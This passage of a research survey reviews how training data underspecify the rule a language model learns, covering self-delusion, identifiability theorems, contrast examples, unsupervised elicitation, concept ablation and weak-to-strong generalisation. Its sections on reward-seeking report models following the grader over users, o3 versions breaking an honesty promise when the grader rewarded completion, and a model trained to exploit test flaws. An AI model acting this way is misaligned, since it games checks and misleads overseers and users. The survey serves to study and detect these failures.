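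Their remedy resembles the search for contrast examples. Any subset of the n possible causes could be the true ones, so they train one network to learn a policy for each of the 2^n subsets. They then ask the expert what to do in the situations where these policies disagree most. When no expert is available, they try out policies and favour the causes used by those that earn the highest rewards.

### When a model treats its own output as evidence

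A confounder causes a further problem when a model's own actions become part of its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly predicts that the box the expert opens will contain the prize.

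When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. But once its choice is part of the input, it predicts with certainty that the chosen box contains the prize, because in the recordings the choice revealed where the prize was. The true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

The error lies in how the model updates its estimate of the hidden variable θ, here the location of the prize. After an expert's action a and its outcome o, the right update is

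P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

After the model's own action, the factor P(a | θ) should go, since the model chose without knowing θ:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

A gambling example shows how damaging that factor can be. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But the model also counts its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by 6, so overall they double. In one run of 20 rounds, such a model played machine 3 in 19 of them, although machine 1 was the best. It settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs, while a model that treated its choices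 as interventions found the best machine in all three.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. A model may guess "Maxwell" when asked who wrote a research paper. In the training text, people who name an author usually know who it is, so a name is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model may therefore continue from its own guess as if Maxwell were the author, and elaborate on the mistake.

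Adding more text by people who know the answer will not fix this, because the problem comes from how the text was produced. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act first and then training it on what an informed expert would have done in the same position. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's own actions, so a fixed set of demonstrations is not enough. They expect the problem to be negligible when the input largely reveals the hidden variable, as it would if the prompt contained the paper's title page.

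Douglas and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results also removes self-delusion. It reduces another problem too, in which a model prompted to succeed avoids plans that people usually fail to complete. In their example, a player chooses hearts or diamonds three times. Starting with hearts wins half the time, and starting with diamonds wins only if the next two choices are also diamonds. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners started with diamonds, so a model that imitates winners starts with diamonds a third of the time, though it then always chooses diamonds twice more and wins. If it repeatedly trains on its own games, imitating the winning ones each time, the share that start with diamonds rises to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths.

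They tested this on small networks playing simple games. They suggest that training assistants on their own outputs, which is now common, helps for the same reason, but the experiments do not show how much of the benefit to language models comes from this.

### Predicting decisions in a changed environment

A model's decisions in a new situation depend on what it has learned about cause and effect, so we can't predict them from its goal alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines which decisions we can rule out from a model's past behaviour, assuming that the model has learned the true effects of its decisions in the training environment and always chooses what it expects to work best.

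In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a value that 40% of the training patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that make identical predictions for the training patients but disagree about the new ones:

| | Success in training, both causal models | Success with the second drug, causal model A | Success with the second drug, causal model B |
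|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI that has learned causal model A will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one that has learned causal model B will choose treatment 0. It is impossible to tell from the training data which model an AI has learned.

The data do set limits. Among the 40% of patients who already had this blood pressure, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked for half. For the other 60%, the results after a change in blood pressure could be anything. Treatment 1 must therefore succeed for between 40% and 100% of the new patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. We could rule out a treatment only if its best possible result were worse than the other's worst. When the AI has no further information about the patient, the theorem reduces to this comparison. We can rule out decision d* if some other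 decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y = 1) > P_{d*}(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_{d*}(z)

Here Y = 1 means success, z is the value that the intervention sets, and the subscript shows which decision was taken. The last two terms give the share of cases for which the data provide no information. If 90% of the training patients already had the new blood pressure, that share would be only 10%, and a clear difference between the treatments would be enough to determine which is better.

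Observations from several environments narrow the limits further. But if the AI learns that something has changed and nobody knows how, earlier data cannot rule out any decision. The limits also widen if the AI's goal is only correlated with the one we observe. For example, if at least 90% of the patients who recover by our measure also recover by the AI's, the guaranteed minimum for treatment 1 falls from 40% to 36%, and treatment 0 is no longer guaranteed to fail for anyone.

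The ambiguity here differs from the one in the vault. Friedl and colleagues consider models that are capable enough to have the right causal model but whose goal training leaves open, whereas Bellot and colleagues fix the goal and leave the causal model open. For a language model, both could be open, and the model may not choose optimally, so its behaviour could be harder to predict than either set of results suggests.

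### Separating factors with varied tasks

Training on several tasks that depend on different features of the text can reduce the ambiguity. *A Unified Causal View of Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies this for instruction tuning, which is finetuning on many tasks with a written instruction for each. Suppose somebody trains a model to recognise positive reviews, using restaurant reviews from people who love pizza. Pizza and praise nearly always occur together in these reviews, so the model may learn to treat the word "pizza" as praise.

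In their model, hidden factors such as topic and tone produce each text, and each task's correct answer depends on some of these factors. Let A_ti be 1 if task t depends on factor i and 0 if it does not. With m tasks, the factors are identifiable if and only if, for every pair of different factors i and j,

(1/m) × Σ_t [A_ti × A_tj + (1 − A_ti) × (1 − A_tj)] < 1

The left side is the share of tasks that depend on both factors or on neither. The condition therefore fails only if exactly the same tasks depend on each factor. Recognising sentiment depends on tone but not topic, and sorting texts by subject depends on topic but not tone, so training on both tasks separates the two factors. Each added task can double the number of distinguishable factors, so ten tasks could in principle separate 1,024. If all ten tasks depend on the same factors, they separate no more factors than a single task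 would.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The datasets must differ enough in their mix of factors, and it must be possible to recover the relevant factors exactly from each answer, apart from noise. An answer that is only "positive" or "negative" seems unlikely to contain enough information for that. Separating tone from topic also doesn't show which of them a sentiment label depends on. If every review in the data that mentions pizza is positive and every other review is negative, tone and topic both predict the label perfectly. The label on a negative review that mentions pizza would show which one it depends on. Chen and colleagues report that a training method based on their theory improved results on unseen tasks, but the method also changes the model's architecture, so the improvement is only indirect support for the theorem.

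### How far the theorems apply to language models

Most of these results assume a known causal diagram. Experts can often draw a plausible one for motorway driving or a clinical decision, but nobody can list all the hidden variables behind a large collection of web text, or even behind a few thousand demonstrations by different people. The π-backdoor criterion is therefore more useful for finding a specific gap, such as account details missing from the transcripts, than for certifying that a dataset has no gaps.

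The finite criterion needs a list of candidate rules, but a large network can represent too many rules to list. If we allow all of them, a finite dataset never determines the behaviour on other inputs, because for any rule that fits the data, another gives the same outputs on every training example and a different output on the next input. Yet language models often generalise as their trainers intended, so something besides the data must affect which rule a model learns.

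In *Lessons from Identifiability for Understanding Large Language Models*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argue that two models can have almost the same test loss after pretraining and still differ markedly in how they extend a rule to unfamiliar inputs, learn from examples in a prompt or respond to finetuning. They attribute these properties to inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some rules rather than others that come from a network's design and training method. During finetuning, what the model learned in pretraining also affects which rules it tends to learn.

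A model may still learn the intended behaviour even when the training data provably do not identify it. The risk of failure depends on whether the model might plausibly learn another rule that fits the data. A model is unlikely to learn "add, unless a number is above 1,000" unless something in pretraining suggests that rule. "Say what the labeller will approve" is much more plausible, because predicting what people will say is close to what pretraining rewards.

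Trainers don't need a complete list of possible rules to narrow them down. If they suspect a particular rival rule, they can look for inputs where it and the intended rule give different answers, and add those inputs to the training data with correct answers. For the insecure-code data, ordinary questions with helpful answers would count against the rule "act against the user". Those examples would still fit the rule "act against the user when writing code", so trainers would need separate examples for that one. This approach fails when nobody can give the correct answers, as with the tampered camera. Trainers then have to rely on training to favour the right rule, or on evidence from inside the network.

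## Which rule a model learns when several fit the data

When several rules fit the training data, researchers can test the trained model on inputs where the rules disagree to find out which one it tends to learn.

### Extractability and contrast examples

A model can represent the right feature and still not use it. When researchers finetuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it labelled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". It had learned to give this label whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal values with over 90% accuracy. The training data partly contradicted the rule BERT learned, since about 10% of the examples with this overlap had the opposite label.

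Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that two factors predict which feature a finetuned model will use. One is the share of contrast examples in the data. The other is extractability, or how easily a classifier built on the pretrained model learns to detect the feature. They measure it with the minimum description length (MDL), the total code length from which EDL is calculated, using labels that state whether the feature is present. A classifier that learns to detect the feature quickly has a low MDL. If t is the feature that really determines the answer and s is a rival that usually accompanies it, the relative extractability of t is

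MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means that the target feature is easier to extract than its rival.

The first experiment trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. Initially, every positive example had the target feature and contained the number 2, while every negative example had neither. Contrast examples, which contained a 2 but lacked the target feature and so had a negative label, then replaced between 0 and 50% of the data. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, replacing 0.1% of the data was enough to eliminate the errors. When the target feature was matching first and last numbers, which was harder to detect and had an MDL about a thousand times that of the presence of a 2, the network kept relying on the 2 even when contrast examples made up a large share of the data.

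Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern when they finetuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature is whether the negation is in the right part of the sentence, so "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The rival rule accepts any sentence with a negation word. For each pair, they measured the smallest share of contrast examples that gave a nearly perfect score. The more extractable the target feature was relative to its rival, the smaller this share was. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

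When the target feature was easier to extract than its rival, models could learn it without any contrast examples. Such data do not identify the target under the finite criterion, so the models' existing tendencies must have led them to it. When the target is harder to extract, one contrast example is enough in principle to rule out the rival, but a model may need hundreds. As with the dashboard light, this is probably because ignoring rare exceptions barely reduces accuracy.

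These preferences can come from pretraining. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) finetuned versions of RoBERTa on data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. It concludes that pretraining can teach a model to favour the grammatical rule, but only with abundant data, although models learn to represent the grammatical features with much less. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar tendency in finetuning with reinforcement learning.

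Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Researchers could test this by using extra training to make a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model needs fewer contrast examples.

### Contrast examples that teach an unwanted rule

Contrast examples can also help a model learn an unwanted rule. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, finetuned models on examples that were associated with an unwanted trait and all shared an incidental cue. On their own, these examples taught the models little or none of the trait. But when the researchers added harmless examples of the same task without the cue, the models learned to show the trait whenever the cue was present.

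Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the original examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so either could account for the trait. The task is more prominent, so the model associates the trait with the task, and the trait does not appear in ordinary conversation. In the harmless examples, the task occurs without the trait, which leaves the cue as the better explanation. The effect was strongest when the harmless examples closely resembled the original ones.

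The regression model is a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain why a large enough set of the original examples sometimes taught the trait without any harmless data. The experiments mostly used small language models, but they suggest that checking batches of training data separately can miss effects that appear only when the batches are combined.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Prompts often contain only a few examples, so more than one rule often fits them. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*) gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could indicate either sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on reviews where the rules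 disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

On the Bayesian account, examples that two rules predict equally well don't change the odds between them, so which rule the model learns depends entirely on how probable each rule was beforehand.

GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length, punctuation and the presence of particular words. When comparing two texts, the pretrained version tended to use superficial features such as shared words. A version finetuned to follow instructions favoured the intended meaning, perhaps because its finetuning had included similar tasks. Neither version showed a clear preference between a comment's toxicity and, for example, the religion it mentioned.

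Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the less usual feature. The table shows how often the models followed that feature on the test inputs, averaged over tasks. At 50%, a model follows the two features equally often.

| Change to the prompt | Pretrained GPT-3 | Instruction-following GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| An instruction naming the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
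| Meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Contrast examples in place of half the examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Contrast examples have a surprisingly weak effect. If each rule predicts labels correctly 90% of the time when it is the true one, a contrast example is nine times as probable under the intended rule as under its rival, and eight of them multiply the odds in favour of the intended rule by about 43 million. An ideal Bayesian predictor would switch to the intended rule unless it had started out almost certain of the other. Si and colleagues suggest that the models work partly by recognising familiar tasks, rather than by learning from the examples how inputs relate to labels.

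Results for individual features fit this suggestion. In a task with pairs of sentences, the instruction-following model sorted texts into government documents and fiction 95.5% of the time when given meaningful labels, up from 28.7%. But when told to use the word overlap between the sentences, it did so 35.4% of the time, slightly down from 39.2%. Later models follow instructions much better, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. But they show that a clear description of a rule may not be enough if the model rarely uses that rule.

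### Finding labels without supervision

If a model already favours the concept a trainer has in mind, the trainer may be able to do without labels. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for labels that make sense together according to the pretrained model. Suppose the task is to mark proposed solutions to mathematics problems as true or false. If the labels follow the model's concept of correctness, the model should be able to predict each one from the others. ICM scores a set of labelled examples D as

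U(D) = α × Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to label y_i for input x_i when the prompt contains the other examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, marking every answer true could score well, because a label that never changes is easy to predict.

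Even 100 examples have 2^100 possible sets of true-or-false labels, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the best score.
4. Keep the changes if the overall score rises. If it falls, keep them only with a probability that shrinks as the search continues or the fall gets larger.
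5. Repeat, sometimes changing earlier labels, then use the results for finetuning.

The resulting models did about as well as models trained on correct labels. In the comparison below, the helpfulness task had no answer key, so its reference labels came from people.

| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% |
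| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People guessed the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so on this task ICM elicited an ability that human labels could not have conveyed well. ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors, probably because even ICM's mistakes were consistent with the model's own concept.

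Anthropic also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

ICM failed when the intended concept was arbitrary. The researchers made pairs of poems and defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. The model, told only to choose the better poem, did no better than chance. It could have recognised the word "sun", but nothing made the sun rule more likely than an ordinary judgement of quality. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes such a concept as not salient to the model.

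*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of both the success and the failure. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's behaviours and shows that maximising coherence is equivalent to finding the behaviours with the shortest description under the pretrained model. According to the theory, the pretrained model is the best practical guide because it has learned from the largest available sample of text. However, a rule that is simple to state can still need a long description under the pretrained model if the model assigns a low probability to that reading of the task.

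### How much the search adds

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods work nearly as well. Prompts containing examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must help by showing the model the format and the kind of task. Another method feeds the model's predictions back to it as new examples and removes contradictions between rounds. It closed 83–100% of the gap in prompting and 91–99% of the corresponding gap in finetuning.

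These results support the view that the models already had the relevant concepts, but they also suggest that the tests were easy. The test on misconceptions was also flawed, because both ICM and the simpler methods used the answer key to decide which labels contradicted each other. This did not reveal the answers directly, but a model that was sure about one answer could sometimes get others right without judging them.

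Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without correct labels for comparison, a user would not know when to stop the search.

The label-free methods also fell behind training on correct labels when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Accuracy with correct labels rose by roughly 10 percentage points, while accuracy with the label-free methods rose less, and in most cases not at all. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new. They did not test ICM itself at this scale.

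### Prominent features that are not the truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that came before ICM, trains a probe without labels. It adds "Yes" and then "No" to each question and records the model's internal values for both versions, x⁺ and x⁻. For each version, the probe p outputs the probability that the answer given is true. Training minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

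The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can satisfy these requirements perfectly. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms zero. In practice, a simple probe can't detect every property, so the result depends on which ones are prominent in the model's internal values.

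Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and a set of film reviews. Label-free probes normally identified the reviews' sentiment well. When each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Two label-free methods detected the word instead of the sentiment, and CCS, a third, did so in a substantial number of runs.

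In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs, because checking whether two words in the prompt matched could have given the same result. Still, they doubt that adding more consistency requirements would solve the problem, because a simulated person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

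ICM also requires labels to be predictable from one another, and it beat CCS by a wide margin on three of the tasks in the table. But labels based on a prominent feature other than truth might be just as predictable from one another. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore made the tests harder in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tried several kinds of probe and a method similar to ICM that uses less compute and reuses the model's predictions as examples. They also tried probes trained on easy questions with known answers.

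Adding a character who agreed with one of two mathematics solutions at random lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Nearly all the methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even with a prompt to judge whether the statements were true.

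Two further tests removed other convenient features of the usual datasets. In one, the task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that were at least 99% safe. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only a probe trained on easy questions scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger of two models. The other test mixed mathematics with statements of political values, which have no agreed answer. All the label-free and easy-question methods were about as confident about the political statements as about the mathematics.

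Combining methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM or finetuning on its labels, so their results do not show that ICM would fail in the same ways. The results do show that success on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence of success on questions people cannot check, where nobody might notice that a method had picked the wrong feature.

### Removing a concept during finetuning

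Concept ablation finetuning (CAFT) changes which rule a model learns without changing the training examples. It starts by looking for directions in the model's internal values that correspond to concepts, using only the training data or the finetuned model's answers to general prompts. A person inspects the text associated with each direction and selects the concepts that the finetuned model should not rely on. Finetuning then proceeds with those directions removed. If v is a direction of length 1 and a is the list of internal values at some point in the network, the network continues with

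a − (a · v)v

This has no component along v, so a rule that depends on the concept no longer helps the model fit the examples, unless the network also represents the concept in some other way.

When researchers applied CAFT to the insecure-code data, some of the directions they removed were associated with crime, violence or secrets. CAFT cut the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6-fold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code. They were also less misaligned than models trained without CAFT on just enough examples to write insecure code to the same degree, so reduced learning does not fully explain the drop in misalignment.

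Another experiment used multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue agreed with the right answer in every training example. In one task, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but gender stereotypes about professions predicted the same answer. Ordinary finetuning led the model to rely on the stereotype. On test examples where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, CAFT raised accuracy on some of the tasks from near 0% to near 100%.

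These results are some of the causal evidence that Lovering and colleagues lacked. The training examples stayed the same, but making one feature unavailable changed the rule the model learned. Removing a feature is cruder than making it harder to extract, but the effect is in the direction their account predicts.

CAFT works only if somebody can find and recognise the unwanted concept. It failed on a task that combined questions about pronouns with questions about subject-verb agreement, because the researchers could not isolate features for such similar concepts. CAFT also rules out certain concepts without specifying the right rule, so the model may learn another unwanted rule. When trainers can supply examples of the right behaviour in the cases that matter, those examples are probably more effective.

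### Following the user or the grader

Reward training can leave the same ambiguity as human labels. A model can earn high rewards by doing what users want or by doing what it expects the grader (the program that scores its outputs) to reward. Contrast examples may not show which rule it has learned, because the grader scores those too.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two rules by changing what a model believes about its grader. They finetune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature f and another party, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If R is the share of outputs with feature f, the measure of reward-seeking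 is

Δ = logit R(grader rewards f, other party opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes f, other party prefers it)

where logit R = ln[R/(1 − R)]. A positive value means that the model tends to follow the grader.

The documents have to cover both parties, because a model that learns only that the grader rewards a certain style might infer that users like it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise that it is being tested. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three versions of an open model from OpenAI, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly showed which party each version had learned to please.

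They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reward-training run that included no safety training. In one task, a model promised to be honest and then had to break the promise to complete its work:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
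| Later | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

So the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 sets of coding tasks with harmless style choices, its tendency to follow the grader over other parties also rose during training, though the strength of this trend varied between sets. Its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

The invented documents may also affect behaviour in other ways. Both sets made the earlier version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two copies removes effects they share equally, but Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out an unnoticed difference in how the documents describe the grader and the other party.

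Training that rewards cheating can make a model more likely to act on its beliefs about the grader. In an open OpenAI model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in tests, these beliefs shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model. If developers punish a reward-seeking model for a particular bad action, it may learn only that the grader penalises that action in that setting. It could then score well on later tests but still follow the grader's preferences where they differ from the developers' intentions.

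## How elicited behaviour carries over to other tasks

Trainers usually want a behaviour to carry over to tasks that their prompt or training data left out. They also want to avoid side effects on those tasks, like the misaligned answers that followed training on insecure code. Both the carry-over and the side effects depend on how general a rule the model has learned.

### Learning to follow instructions

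Early evidence of wide transfer came from instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei and colleagues at Google wrote instructions for 62 datasets and sorted them into 12 kinds of task, such as translation and reading comprehension. They finetuned a 137-billion-parameter model on some kinds and tested it on others. With no examples in the prompt, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Its performance on held-out kinds improved as they trained it on more kinds of task. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, the same finetuning lowered performance on held-out tasks.

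Later studies used many more tasks. Wang and colleagues collected over 1,600 for *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) and found that performance on unseen tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, so going from 100 tasks to 200 helps about as much as going from 400 to 800. Using more than about 64 examples per task added little.

Chung and colleagues trained models on up to 1,836 tasks for *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), but most of the improvement came from the first 282. They suggest that the later tasks may have been too similar to the earlier ones, or that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to express what it already knows. Both explanations are plausible. Extra tasks help a model separate the features of a text only if those tasks depend on different features, and a model that has learned to follow instructions has little to gain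 from more practice.

### Training on easy questions

Instruction tuning needs tasks that people can label, and for some tasks correct labels are hard to get. On sufficiently specialised physics problems, people with PhDs or studying for them can get as many as 40% wrong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, therefore tested whether easy questions could stand in for hard ones. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions and with no examples at all:

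supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

If a model scores 60% with no examples, 70% after training on hard questions and 68% after training on easy ones, then training on easy questions gives 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones does.

"Training" here includes putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, fitting a simple classifier to the model's internal values, and finetuning with a memory-saving form of LoRA. Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In school mathematics, for example, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven. Across four sets of questions, easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, and the result held for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Easy data could work better than hard data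 when the easy data were cheaper to collect or had fewer labelling errors. Performance may start to decline, though, once the difference in difficulty between training and test questions is large enough.

Hase and colleagues hypothesise that easy questions elicit knowledge and skills that the model can then apply to questions of any difficulty. But some of the gain may come from learning the format, which an easy question shows as well as a hard one. This may be why even examples with random labels helped in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments. Repeating Hase and colleagues' experiment with random labels on the easy questions would show how much of the recovery depends on correct answers. The original experiment also used only hard questions with known answers, so it cannot show what happens on questions that nobody can answer.

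### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People may also have to supervise models on questions that they themselves often get wrong. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI simulated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the fallible person. They finetuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and finetuned a much stronger model on those labels. They measured success with

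performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it was finetuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, ordinary finetuning recovered only about 10%.

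How impressive these figures are depends on the baseline. Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 70% without finetuning, 75% after finetuning on weak labels and 80% after finetuning on correct ones. Finetuning on weak labels has then recovered 75% of the gap that Burns and colleagues measure, which runs from the weak model's score to the strong model's score with correct labels. But it has recovered only half of the gap between the strong model's scores without finetuning and with correct labels. Hase and colleagues prefer the second comparison because, in their experiments, a strong model without finetuning greatly outperformed a trained weak one.

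A strong model can outperform a weaker supervisor if it already has the right concept and cannot easily predict the supervisor's mistakes. This probably happened when Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on Llama-7B's solutions. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, says researchers still need evidence about when weak-to-strong methods work, how large the remaining errors are and whether an adversary could exploit them.

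### Other differences between training and use

New tasks can differ from the training data in ways other than difficulty. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) presents GENIES, a benchmark of 15 pairs of datasets. In each pair, a model learns to judge answers from one dataset and then has to judge answers from the other. The table gives some of the benchmark's differential elicitation scores, where higher is better, for LoRA and for MMS and LAT, two methods that look for a useful direction in the model's internal values.

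| Training data | Test data | LoRA | MMS | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history, textbook | US history, fiction | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Easy coding tasks | Hard coding tasks | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| Short answers | Long answers | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| General instructions and questions | Sycophancy | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| General instructions and questions | Survival and influence | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

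None of the methods was consistently best. LoRA generalised well from textbooks to fiction, but from short answers to long ones it scored far below the random baseline of 0.52. A model that had learned to prefer short answers would fail in this way. LAT was the best of the three methods on sycophancy and the worst on survival and influence, so a method's success on one kind of change does not reliably predict its success on another.

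### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

The results of Hase and colleagues held for both prompting and finetuning. The choice between the two matters more with new facts. A model finetuned on the statement that B's mother is A often cannot name A's son, although it can do so easily when the statement is in its prompt. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in a prompt or through finetuning. One dataset described invented celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, and the model had to pick the right name out of four when given the description. It was almost perfect with the whole dataset in its prompt, but scored near zero after finetuning. The finetuned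 model did worse than guessing because it always chose names that had followed a description in training.

Prompting also worked better than finetuning with nonsense words, but the gap was smaller. The model was given "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting also worked much better than finetuning on syllogisms, such as inferring from "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp" that all troff are yomp. Finetuning still beat chance on these, perhaps because associating words that occur together can also produce some valid conclusions.

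To test a richer body of knowledge, Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, and wrote 2,200 short documents about them. Here finetuning alone produced some correct reversals. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can infer that eagles are birds from their wings, as well as by reversing the first fact. Prompting was still better overall, but neither method did well on categories whose only stated fact was the larger category they belonged to.

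Finetuning improved when Lampinen and colleagues used the model's own inferences as extra training data:

1. Show the model one sentence and ask it to rephrase and reverse it.
2. Show it one document along with the rest of the dataset, and ask for everything that follows from combining them.
3. Add these statements to the original data and finetune on everything.

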